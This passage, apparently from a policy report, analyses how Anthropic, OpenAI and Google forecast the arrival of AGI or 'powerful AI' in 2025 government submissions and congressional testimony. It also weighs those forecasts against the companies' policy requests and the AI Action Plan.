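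Anthropic was more specific about danger. Its own tests had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development. The company said that exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes had confirmed this, but the footnote for those exercises links to the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic expected dramatic advances over the next two to four years, especially in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2023, Amodei had told the Senate that the biological danger was two to three years away, so the forecast period had started again, although Anthropic was now predicting advances in general and not the specific ability to fill in every missing step.

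Anthropic added on its website that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code (its tool for programmers) and its competitors' systems showed greater ability and autonomy. All of this shows that AI was improving, but to infer a date of late 2026 for powerful AI, a reader would also need to know how much more improvement it required.

The submission makes one specific numerical forecast, that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts. Anyone can check this against the power supply of the largest clusters without first agreeing on what intelligence means. If the most capable models of 2027 do require five gigawatts each, then powerful AI in 2027 may depend on someone building the power supply in time, a condition Anthropic did not state. Anthropic asked the government to help build that supply, and warned that developers might otherwise move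 abroad or postpone important research. Yet it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", whether or not the help came.

### OpenAI approaches AGI

OpenAI's submission of 13 March gives no date for AGI. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that "America's world-leading AI sector approaches artificial general intelligence". He did not define AGI or say how close the sector was or how fast it was progressing. His forecast was about the sector as a whole, not OpenAI specifically.

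In the same sentence, Lehane described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year is China's target for leading the world in AI, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of when AGI would arrive. China could take the lead without anyone having built AGI, or could still be behind when an American company builds it.

Altman had been far more definite with Trump two months earlier, and would be again before the Senate two months later. It is unclear why OpenAI left the date out of its submission. Doubt on Altman's part would explain it only if he had briefly become less confident in March. OpenAI may have been more cautious in a public document, which others could quote back at the company, than Altman was on the phone. Lehane also didn't need a date to argue for more infrastructure and fewer state laws.

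What he offered in its place were three "scaling principles", general claims about how AI improves.

#### Intelligence and the logarithm of resources

According to Lehane, the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". In symbols, with *I* for intelligence and *R* for resources:

*I* = *k* × log₁₀ *R* + *c*

Here *k* and *c* are constants. The logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2 and of 1,000 is 3, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, *k*, to intelligence. If a company spends $100 million on one model and $1 billion on the next, the second model adds *k* and costs an extra $900 million. Adding *k* again requires a $10 billion model, which costs an extra $9 billion.

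On its own this is discouraging, because each step of progress is ten times more expensive than the last. Lehane answered that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps. Suppose each step multiplied the value of a model by ten. Value would then grow as fast as cost, and a $10 billion model would be as good an investment as a $1 billion one. If each step only doubled the value, companies would soon have to stop. Super-exponential growth means the multiplier itself keeps rising, perhaps from 10 to 20 to 50, so larger models eventually become better and better investments.

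The case for spending on ever-larger models depends far more on this claim about value than on the logarithm. Lehane introduced the claim with "we believe" and gave no evidence for it. He called the scaling laws "incredibly precise over many orders of magnitude", but the most precise measurements were of how well models predict text as they grow. It takes a further argument to connect better text prediction to intelligence, and another to connect that to economic value.

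Lehane added that OpenAI had found a second way to use resources. Companies used to improve models mainly by putting more resources into training, but reasoning models such as o1 also do better when they use more computing power on each answer. Either method moves a company along the curve, but the curve does not show where AGI lies, so the principle cannot be used to predict when it will arrive.

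#### Falling prices

Lehane's next principle was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which leads people to use much more of it. He compared this with Moore's law, which he took to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, a 1.4-fold improvement each year.

His example was the price of a token, the small piece of text by which companies measure and sell a model's work. It fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than the 18- to 32-fold fall that his rule of tenfold a year predicts over 15 to 18 months. The example therefore supports the idea that prices were falling very quickly, but not the tenfold figure. It also compares only two products from one company, OpenAI, which can cut its prices because of competition as well as lower costs.

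Cheaper AI matters a great deal to a government that wants to know how soon a technology will spread, but it is little help in predicting when a new capability will first appear. If a model can't do a chemist's job at any price, cutting the price by 90% won't enable it to.

#### Shorter and shorter waits

Lehane's last principle was that the calendar time needed to improve a model keeps shrinking. Computers used to take 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, or standard test. That fell to five years and later to one or two. He saw "no reason" why this would stop in the near future.

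He named no benchmarks, so an official could not check the figures. Part of the trend may also come from how researchers design tests. They make each new test just too hard for the best current models, because a test on which every model scores zero is of little use for comparing them. As models improve and more people write tests, models may start out closer to beating each new one. And a model can beat humans on a benchmark long before it can replace them at work, as deep research's high scores and confident errors suggest.

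The principle is also hard to reconcile with the logarithmic rule. If resources grow by a constant factor each year, the rule gives the same gain every year, but shrinking waits suggest that progress is accelerating. Both can be true if resources grow by a larger factor each year, if better algorithms make the same resources go further, or if benchmarks have become easier to beat for the reasons above. Lehane didn't say which explanation applied, though an official should expect AGI much sooner if progress is truly accelerating.

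### Google's single mention

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also filed on 13 March, mentions AGI once, on the tenth of its 12 pages. Google wrote that rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", meant the government needed to do more to secure American leadership and national security. Google did not define AGI or say when it would arrive. The phrase can't be tested, because any improvement in AI could count as progress toward AGI, even if AGI were a century away.

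Google's policy website describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", but the company's blog post about its submission did not mention AGI. Google presented AI to the administration mainly as a source of scientific breakthroughs and economic growth.

The figures in Google's submission concern computing and electricity. Google cited a year-old projection from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that AI data centres would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power worldwide in 2026 than in 2024. It also stated that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months.

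Doubling every six months means a tenfold increase about every 20 months, which is one step of intelligence under OpenAI's logarithm. That allows 2.3 steps between March 2025 and the end of Trump's term in January 2029. If AGI was two steps beyond the best models of March 2025, it would arrive around July 2028 and Altman's forecast to Trump would be right. If it was three steps beyond, it would arrive around March 2030. The calculation is crude, since it ignores better algorithms and the extra computing that reasoning models use for each answer. But it shows that the White House most needed to know how many steps away AGI was, which neither company told it.

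### What an official could learn from the documents

The following table sets the companies' main forecasts side by side, with Anthropic's website announcement included for comparison.

| Source | Capability or event | Date | Probability | Conditions | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI, with four properties | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None; "could" | None stated | "Current research trajectories" |
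| Anthropic, submission | "Powerful AI technology" | By January 2029 | None; "will" | None stated | The rapid pace of development |
| Anthropic, submission | Training one frontier model takes about 5 gigawatts | By 2027 | None; "project" | None stated | None |
| Anthropic, website | Powerful AI, with the same four properties | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Above one half, implied by "expect" | None stated | Amodei's essay; recent models |
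| Lehane, for OpenAI | AGI, undefined | None | None; "approaches" | None stated | Three scaling principles |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | China overtakes the United States in AI | 2030, as China's aim | None | None stated | DeepSeek's R1 model, as a sign of a narrowing lead |
| Google | AGI, undefined | None | None; "progress toward" | None stated | "Rapid advances" |
| Google | AI data centres need nearly 40 gigawatts more worldwide | 2024 to 2026 | None; "may" | Widespread adoption of AI | SemiAnalysis' projection |

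An official who read only the three submissions would have learned that Anthropic expected something extraordinary before the next presidential inauguration, and would have read a fairly clear description of it. The official would also have learned that all three companies expected to need much more electricity, and that OpenAI thought larger investments would keep producing better models.

The companies differed much more in what they chose to write to the White House than in what their leaders and researchers believed, so the same official would probably have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was an outlier. Altman had already told Trump that AGI would come within his term, the same timeframe Anthropic gave for powerful AI. Google's silence did not mean it disagreed, since a month later Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind called powerful AI by 2030 "plausible".

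Nothing in the documents would have helped an official choose between an arrival date of 2027 and, say, 2035. None of the companies gave a percentage probability for AGI or powerful AI, described how far current models fell short, or named a result that would change its mind. Anthropic did offer one early test by predicting that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning of more visible, large-scale economic effects" from AI. An official could have checked that within ten months, but would first have needed to ask Anthropic how large an effect it meant.

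## What the companies asked for alongside their forecasts

Policy requests filled most of the pages that the companies sent to the White House in March 2025. An official who couldn't check the forecasts could still use the requests to help judge how much to trust the forecasts. A request supports a forecast if it makes sense mainly when powerful AI is close and the company wouldn't have wanted it otherwise, but few of the requests meet both conditions.

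### Power and money

Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The target allowed for several developers to train models and run the finished ones. To meet it, Anthropic suggested faster permits, federal land for power stations and data centres, and some existing federal money.

The forecast only partly justifies the request for 50 gigawatts. If powerful AI could emerge in late 2026, the computers that trained it would have to be running before most of that power existed. The new power would matter more afterwards, for running the many copies that make up the "country of geniuses". And Anthropic would want the electricity even without the forecast, as was true of the industry's requests for power in 2024.

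Lehane, for OpenAI, asked for tax credits, loans, and "government offtake and guarantees" as well as help with permits. Under an offtake agreement, a customer promises in advance to buy what a plant will produce, here computing power, so that lenders feel safe. The request is in some tension with his claims that more intelligence brings super-exponential value and that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects. A company so sure of demand shouldn't need the government to guarantee it. A guarantee would still be useful if lenders were less sure, as they may have been, but it would leave taxpayers with part of the loss if OpenAI's expectations proved wrong.

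### Chips

Anthropic's requests on chips fit its forecast much better. It wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which reasoning models do in huge amounts during later training. At the time, buyers in many countries could order chips without a licence review if the order was below 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million worth, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

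A short timeline strengthens the case for chip export controls. If powerful AI is two years away, delaying China by two years could decide who builds it first. Over 20 years, China would have time to make its own chips, and the controls may push it to do so sooner. But Anthropic also gains from the controls, because they weaken Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and leave more chips for American buyers, while Nvidia loses sales.

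Google asked for nearly the opposite. It wanted "balanced" controls and complained that the Biden administration's last rule on AI exports put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", which include Google. OpenAI's position was between the two. It wanted to keep strict controls on China, and perhaps extend them to more chips, but remove the caps on computing power for friendly countries, which it described partly in terms of market size. All three companies thought AI was advancing very fast, but each asked for the chip policy that suited its business.

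Just Security compared the companies' submissions with those of other organisations, including some that sell no AI models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, supported Anthropic's request for agreements against chip smuggling. But the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, thought that existing export controls hurt American firms without meaningfully slowing China.

### Tests and state laws

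Of the companies' requests, government testing follows most directly from a forecast of powerful AI. Anthropic wanted the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests with the companies, and give evaluators the staff and classified computers to run them. This was less than Amodei had asked for in 2023, when he wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic now thought the government should first build the capacity to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and then require tests if the evidence showed such risks.

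OpenAI and Google wanted testing to stay voluntary and Congress to override state laws on frontier AI. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. He proposed that companies share information with the federal government in exchange for protection from state rules and from some liability. Google added that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse of their models, and that governments should not make developers disclose trade secrets.

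Both companies would obviously gain from this, but a near date for AGI does little to support it. A near date may be a reason to have one national standard instead of 50 state ones, but it is also a reason to have some binding standard soon, and neither company proposed compulsory federal tests to replace the state laws. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which is true whether AGI is two or 50 years away.

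### Training data and federal customers

On copyright, Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google also wanted to protect training on copyrighted work, and asked for exemptions from privacy law for publicly available information and an easier way to challenge bad patents. These requests are based on the need for training data, which doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. They would save the companies licence fees and lawsuits at the expense of others, such as the publishers in the News/Media Alliance, which asked the White House to support licensing deals.

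All three companies wanted federal agencies to buy AI faster. Anthropic proposed that the administration find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. OpenAI complained that security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for commercial customers. It suggested a faster route whose criteria might include having a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, a requirement that OpenAI would easily meet but a small newcomer might not. Google wanted agencies to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to resist product bundling. It did not name any vendors but was probably referring to Microsoft.

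A government that expects powerful AI soon should learn to use it, but government purchases of AI would also bring the companies revenue from their existing models, even if the next ones disappointed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the White House about wasting money on "snake oil".

Anthropic's least noticed request may fit its forecast best. It wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses in more detail how they use AI, and the White House to study how AI might affect the tax base. There is little reason to hurry with this unless large economic changes are near, and Anthropic would gain almost nothing from it. But Anthropic gave up nothing by asking, so the request is weak evidence that the company believed its forecast.

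### Whether interest discredits a forecast

Suspicion of companies that advise their own regulators is much older than AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption, since firms often shape rules in subtle ways. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends the suspicion to forecasts, arguing that technology leaders use the uncertainty around AGI, including its vague definition and shifting dates, to influence or erode regulation while keeping their economic power. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) argues more simply that talk of imminent AGI brings the labs more users, data and revenue.

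The argument is that a company profits from predicting powerful AI whether or not it is coming, so it would make the prediction either way, and officials learn nothing from hearing it. The forecast may still be true, but officials need some other reason to believe it.

A related worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can judge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) classified the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study covers only written comments, so companies may still overwhelm officials in private. But its result fits the March submissions,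 where the forecasts had too little evidence behind them.

The companies know things outsiders don't, because their staff see unreleased models and the results of training runs months before anyone else. This helped persuade Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, to join OpenAI in 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But inside evidence helps an official only if the company shows it, or if the company would have made a different forecast if the evidence had been bad.

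Another reason given for trusting the companies' forecasts is that they back them with money, but the spending is at most evidence that they are sincere, and sincere people are often wrong about dates. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate was a promise rather than money already spent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Stargate had sharply cut back its near-term plans, though OpenAI and Oracle had also just agreed to build another 4.5 gigawatts of data centres. Large data centres can also pay for themselves without AGI if enough people use ordinary chatbots, and much of the money at risk belongs to investors and lenders.

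Some requests would burden the company making them, such as the compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in 2023. By July 2025, Anthropic also wanted a national law requiring developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks, and it opposed blocking states from passing their own protections if Congress did nothing.

However, a publication rule, like those tests, might burden some of Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks, so the rule would add little to their work and more to that of a competitor starting from nothing. The chip controls would mostly burden Nvidia and Chinese developers rather than Anthropic. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than trying to create new barriers, so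 a request for new rules is slightly more surprising than the cynical account suggests.

A company that asks for more government power also takes a risk, because officials may use that power against it. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic requested export restrictions on certain model weights, the files that make up a trained model. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, by Ball's account, and users lost access to Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic could hardly have foreseen this in 2025, so it is little evidence of what the company believed then.

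On balance, the burdens Anthropic proposed for itself are modest evidence that its forecasts were sincere. The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI. Its clearest proposal to burden itself was to make AI companies give computing power to public universities, which is unrelated to when AGI arrives. Google mostly asked for fewer obligations.

### How far a company's word should move an official

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument about commercial interest more exact. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI will arrive by the end of 2027, and a company then predicts that it will. Suppose also that, because the prediction is good for business, the company would make it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured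 the real ones.

Now imagine 1,000 such situations. Powerful AI arrives on time in 200 of them, and the company predicts it in 190. It fails to arrive in the other 800, and the company predicts it in 640. The official has heard the prediction 830 times, and it was right 190 times:

P(true | company predicts it) = 190 / (190 + 640) ≈ 23%

The official's estimate should therefore rise from 20 per cent to only about 23.

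Suppose the official instead has an independent test, perhaps a government laboratory's check on whether models are improving at week-long tasks fast enough to meet the date. It comes out positive 80 per cent of the time if the forecast is true and 20 per cent if it is false. That gives 160 correct positives and 160 mistaken ones:

P(true | test is positive) = 160 / (160 + 160) = 50%

The test misses more true cases than the company does, but it is far more informative because it is usually negative when the forecast is false.

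Hearing the same prediction from several companies adds less evidence than one might expect. Three companies with these habits would raise the estimate to just under 30 per cent if they judged independently. But they read the same research and have similar incentives, so the true figure would be lower.

Silence could be more revealing. If this company said nothing despite its incentive to speak, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Google, which gave no date in March 2025, because Google evidently said little to the government about AGI as a habit, whatever its researchers thought.

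The result depends on the gap between how likely a company is to make the prediction if it is true (95 per cent) and if it is false (80 per cent). An official who thought the second figure was only 30 per cent should put the chance that the prediction is true at about 44 per cent. Requests that would really hurt the company matter because they are a reason to think it wouldn't make such predictions lightly.

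A request can be reasonable even if the forecast behind it has a low probability. At 23 per cent, hiring a few good evaluators is a cheap precaution, while guaranteeing a huge data centre risks a lot of money. Government testing could also eventually let officials stop relying on Anthropic's word.

### What the AI Action Plan took up

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, includes many of the policies the companies asked for. But it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, or give a year by which AI should reach any level of ability.

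| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| New power for AI | All three; Anthropic named 50 gigawatts | Faster permits, federal land and a stronger grid, but no gigawatt target |
| Government testing | Anthropic, compulsory if evidence justified it; OpenAI and Google, voluntary | Tests by CAISI in partnership with developers, with no duty to take part |
| Chip controls | Anthropic, tighter; OpenAI, looser for friendly countries; Google, "balanced" | Stronger enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines; no mention of the H20 |
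| Overriding state laws | OpenAI and Google | No override, but agencies may limit funds to states whose AI rules would make the money less effective |
| Training on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Nothing |
| Purchase guarantees for data centres | OpenAI | Nothing |
| AI for federal staff | All three | Access for all employees whose work could benefit, as far as practicable |
| Economic monitoring | Anthropic | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, and a research hub |

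The plan gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on electricity, testing and federal use, and Anthropic said so the day it was released. But the company wanted the plan to do more on transparency, and it objected to the administration's recent reversal on exporting the H20 to China. OpenAI and Google wanted state laws overridden and got only financial pressure on the states, though Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding those laws would take an act of Congress. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the plan's failure to mention copyright "an odd omission" given the lawsuits under way.

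The companies' comments may not have caused any of this. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called the public comments "essential", but he was thanking thousands of people. Trump had promised more energy before the companies wrote, and both Anthropic and OpenAI praised his existing policies while asking for more of the same. Tran and colleagues reviewed research on whether comments influence other federal rules and found mixed results. Some studies find that well-funded businesses have disproportionate influence, while large computational studies find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain.

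Someone expecting powerful AI could have written a few passages of the plan. It describes an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future". It also tells the research hub on jobs to plan for a range of possible AI impacts, which is a sensible way to prepare for a forecast without accepting it. But the plan also says that the bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools, which suggests that the government did not expect Nobel-level AI within 18 months.

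Opinions differed on whether the plan was wise to leave out AGI. CNAS's article approved, because the term has no clear definition and distracts from how people actually use AI. AEI's *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* worried that the country would be unprepared for machines that could outthink their creators. Both can be partly right, since a government can prepare for dangerous abilities without using the term. But the plan included no dates or levels of ability that officials could use to tell whether AI was moving faster than they had assumed.

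Ball later gave a different reason for the omission. On the day of release, he had described the plan as steps for the next one to three years, a period that includes both of Anthropic's dates. In June 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected models with frightening hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but that Washington "wasn't living in that world". He said he therefore wrote for the officials of 2025 and hoped they would reread the plan once they took AGI more seriously. This is one drafter's recollection, from just before he started work at OpenAI, and it doesn't show what the plan's three signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, believed about the dates.

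## Testimony and further submissions, May to December 2025

After March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave forecasts at three congressional hearings, and OpenAI wrote to the White House twice more. The companies rarely worded their forecasts the same way twice. A speaker who changes "could" to "will" may have become more certain, but may also be summarising an old opinion loosely or answering a slightly different question.

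### Altman before the Senate Commerce Committee

On 8 May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in writing that OpenAI was "confident that we'll reach [AGI] during President Trump's time in office". Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, three years and eight months after the testimony. Altman did not say whether "we" meant OpenAI or the whole field, so it is unclear whether the forecast would be correct if Google built AGI first.

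"Confident" is a stronger word than Altman had used in public. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying earlier that AGI would "probably" arrive during Trump's term. Altman gave no numerical probability either time, so he may have become surer or just chosen a stronger word.

Senators who only listened to Altman's opening statement did not hear the forecast. According to the U.S. Senate's printed record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, he departed from his script to talk about learning to program in an attic in St Louis, and said that his written testimony covered "the basics". He did say that AI would be at least as big as the internet, but people who think AGI is decades away could agree with that.

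The written testimony also includes a prediction for each of three years:

- In 2025, OpenAI "will release" tools for sophisticated software engineering, and agents that can make doctor's appointments and help to run a business.
- In 2026, AI "may unlock" a new wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments on climate, health and national security.
- In 2027, robots that use AI "could" take over routine physical tasks, so that AI raises productivity outside the office too.

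Altman sensibly used weaker verbs for later years, so weak that his two predictions for those years can hardly fail. His prediction for 2025 was largely about OpenAI's own product plans, and OpenAI could decide what counted as "sophisticated". He took more of a risk when he added that the agents would be "super assistants" to workers in every industry and scientists in every field.

Being confident of AGI by January 2029 is compatible with being unsure about useful robots in 2027. The AGI deadline allows an extra year, and Altman's definition of AGI requires human-level work only "in many fields", none of which has to be physical.

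Altman's view of regulation had changed more clearly than his view of AGI. In 2023 he had suggested licensing the most capable models, and expecting AGI soon would normally strengthen the case for licensing. But when Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the government to approve AI models in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still accepted that AI needed some guardrails, but he thought America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" and that regulation should not slow American companies down.

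### OpenAI's letters on energy and science

OpenAI's next submission to OSTP was almost entirely about energy and industry. On 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, for the whole economy, not only AI. The United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China 429, a difference he called the "electron gap". In March he had written that the American AI sector was approaching AGI, but in October he mentioned AGI only when describing OpenAI's mission, and he gave no date for AI reaching any level of ability.

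Lehane did give an economic forecast, citing an internal OpenAI analysis which found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to GDP over three years. He did not describe the analysis. Spending on buildings and power plants counts towards GDP whether or not the finished data centres ever run an AGI, so an official could accept the estimate and still think AGI was 30 years away.

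In the letter, Lehane also asked for tax credits that would cover AI data centres, loan guarantees for manufacturers, and protection from state laws on frontier model safety for companies that worked with CAISI. He wrote that OpenAI's own building plans for the next five years would need about a fifth of the country's existing workforce in some skilled trades. These requests depend on demand for AI, and Lehane could show that demand without asking anyone to take it on trust, because ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled since March to more than 800 million.

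On 18 December, OpenAI made further forecasts in another submission to OSTP, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025). Chan Park, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, called 2026 the "Year of AI and Science" and wrote that models would that year be able to analyse research across fields, help to design experiments, and shorten research cycles from days or weeks to hours.

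Park was firmer than Altman had been in May but promised less. Altman thought AI "may" unlock a new wave of breakthroughs by designing experiments, whereas Park wrote that OpenAI believed models "will be able to" help design them. Park also expected AI only to begin unlocking breakthroughs in 2026. The firmer verb alone does not show that OpenAI had become more optimistic about science.

Park said some of this had already happened. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had helped design a cloning method that made one laboratory process 79 times more efficient. It had identified in minutes the likely cause of a change in human immune cells that had puzzled scientists for months, and had suggested an experiment that proved it. It had also contributed an idea that let mathematicians finish a proof they were stuck on, and had helped physicists do months of fusion analysis in days. If so,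 the forecast for 2026 was mainly about how often such results would occur, which Park did not quantify.

Park's test results were more systematic than the laboratory examples. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model, correctly answered over 93 per cent of questions on a doctorate-level science test and solved more than 40 per cent of a set of problems that professional mathematicians find challenging. These results made the forecast for 2026 quite believable, though OpenAI had chosen only successes as its laboratory examples and gave no count of the failures. Park stressed that AI had not replaced the scientists in any of these examples.

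Park asked the government to give researchers large-scale access to frontier AI, and to invest in projects such as Stargate or buy computing power from them. OpenAI would profit from both. Like Lehane, Park gave no date for AGI. Neither letter needed one, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence in Altman's forecast.

### Clark's dates

Anthropic's main witness in 2025 was Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, who had earlier run policy at OpenAI. On 25 June he appeared before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written testimony, Clark (2025) said he believed that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027".

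The word "buildable" makes Clark's claim even more cautious than Anthropic's March submission, which said that powerful AI "could emerge". A system is buildable once someone has the knowledge and computers to make it, even if nobody has done so. Clark could therefore still defend his claim if no such system existed in the spring of 2027.

Clark also loosened the definition. In March, Anthropic had listed four properties of powerful AI, but he described it only as a "major advancement beyond today's capabilities" and said the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was a useful way to think about it. A good new model in 2026 might count as a major advancement while falling far short of a country of geniuses.

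The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that Clark gave several other dates when members questioned him:

- He told Representative Darin LaHood that "extremely powerful systems" would be built in about 18 months, and that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026.
- He told Representative Seth Moulton that "very powerful systems" would arrive in "single-digit years", which could mean as many as nine.
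- He told Representative Jill Tokuda that, if Anthropic was right, truly powerful systems would exist in "several years", and that Congress should be ready to discuss their effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so".
- He told Representative Ro Khanna that the timeline he had given in the hearing was that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

That last answer was an inaccurate summary. Clark had started the morning by giving a date by which powerful AI might be possible, but within 100 minutes he was describing it as the date when powerful AI would arrive.

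Clark's dates differed partly because he was answering different questions. LaHood and Moulton asked about a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Clark used the short timeline to argue for a federal law, or for leaving states free to act if Congress did not. Tokuda mentioned Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue, then asked whether companies like Anthropic should help pay for the infrastructure they relied on. Clark gave his nearest dates when he wanted the government to act and his furthest when the subject was his company's money, which could look self-serving. But powerful AI would take time to affect society, so it was reasonable to expect the discussion about payments to come about two years after the technology arrived.

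Khanna also asked whether the law should require outside checks on some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early to say, because companies and the government first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. On that schedule, the tests would be ready in June 2026. Congress would then have six to nine months before powerful AI arrived to decide whether to make them compulsory, which is very little time to pass a law.

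Neither of the other witnesses supported Clark's date. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought superintelligence might come within several years but said nobody knew when AGI would arrive. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said AI's development was difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

### The tests Clark described

In 2023 Amodei had withheld the figures from Anthropic's biological study, but Clark gave the House some numbers. He used them to show that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was about six months behind the best American models, and that the government needed its own tests. He did not link them to the date he gave for powerful AI, although they are the best evidence in his testimony of how fast models were improving.

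In one test, a model writes code to speed up the training of another AI model. Another set of tests covers the design and acquisition of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Clark reported these results:

| Model or person | Released | Median training speed-up | Pathogen score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 26.25% | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.4% | About 17 |
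| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Not given | About 50 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 8.5% | About 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not given | Over 80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200% | Not given |
| Experienced software engineer | – | 400% | Not given |

Anthropic also gave the models ten difficult hacking challenges that required finding and exploiting software flaws. The updated R1 solved three every time, and succeeded about 40 per cent of the time on another that the original had never solved. It still did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 overall, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 beat it on six of the ten.

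DeepSeek's R1 outperformed the newest Claude models on one set of very hard questions about biological weapons, and both companies' models outperformed human experts. The updated R1 was also much more willing to help with dangerous requests. It refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Refusals depend on a developer's safeguards and do not indicate when powerful AI will arrive.

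The training test is more relevant to the forecast, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring powerful AI sooner. If a 200 per cent speed-up means that training runs three times as fast, Claude went from making training 1.26 times as fast to 3 times as fast in seven months, and the engineer made it 5 times as fast. Claude would match the engineer around the end of September 2025 if its result kept growing by the same percentage each month, or in January 2026 if it kept growing by the same amount.

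These dates are rough because they come from only two models, and Opus models are larger than Sonnet ones. As expected, they are much earlier than Clark's date for powerful AI, because matching one engineer at one task is far easier than matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The results support Clark's claim that models were improving very quickly, but he did not say what score on any test would mean that powerful AI had arrived.

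### Anthropic's later statements

Members of the committee sent Clark further questions, which he answered in writing on 10 September. He now referred to a "2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge", without defining "very powerful" (Clark, 2025). This was firmer than "could be buildable", but the window was much wider, at two years.

Clark used the two-year window to argue against selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, sales the Trump administration had recently decided to license. He said Chinese developers would have the chips in time to catch up during those two years. He also reported that R1 had temporarily cut America's lead from 18 months to 6. Although Clark did not make the calculation himself, these figures imply that if American companies built powerful AI at the end of 2026, a Chinese developer six months behind would have it by mid-2027, and one 18 months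 behind would have it in mid-2028.

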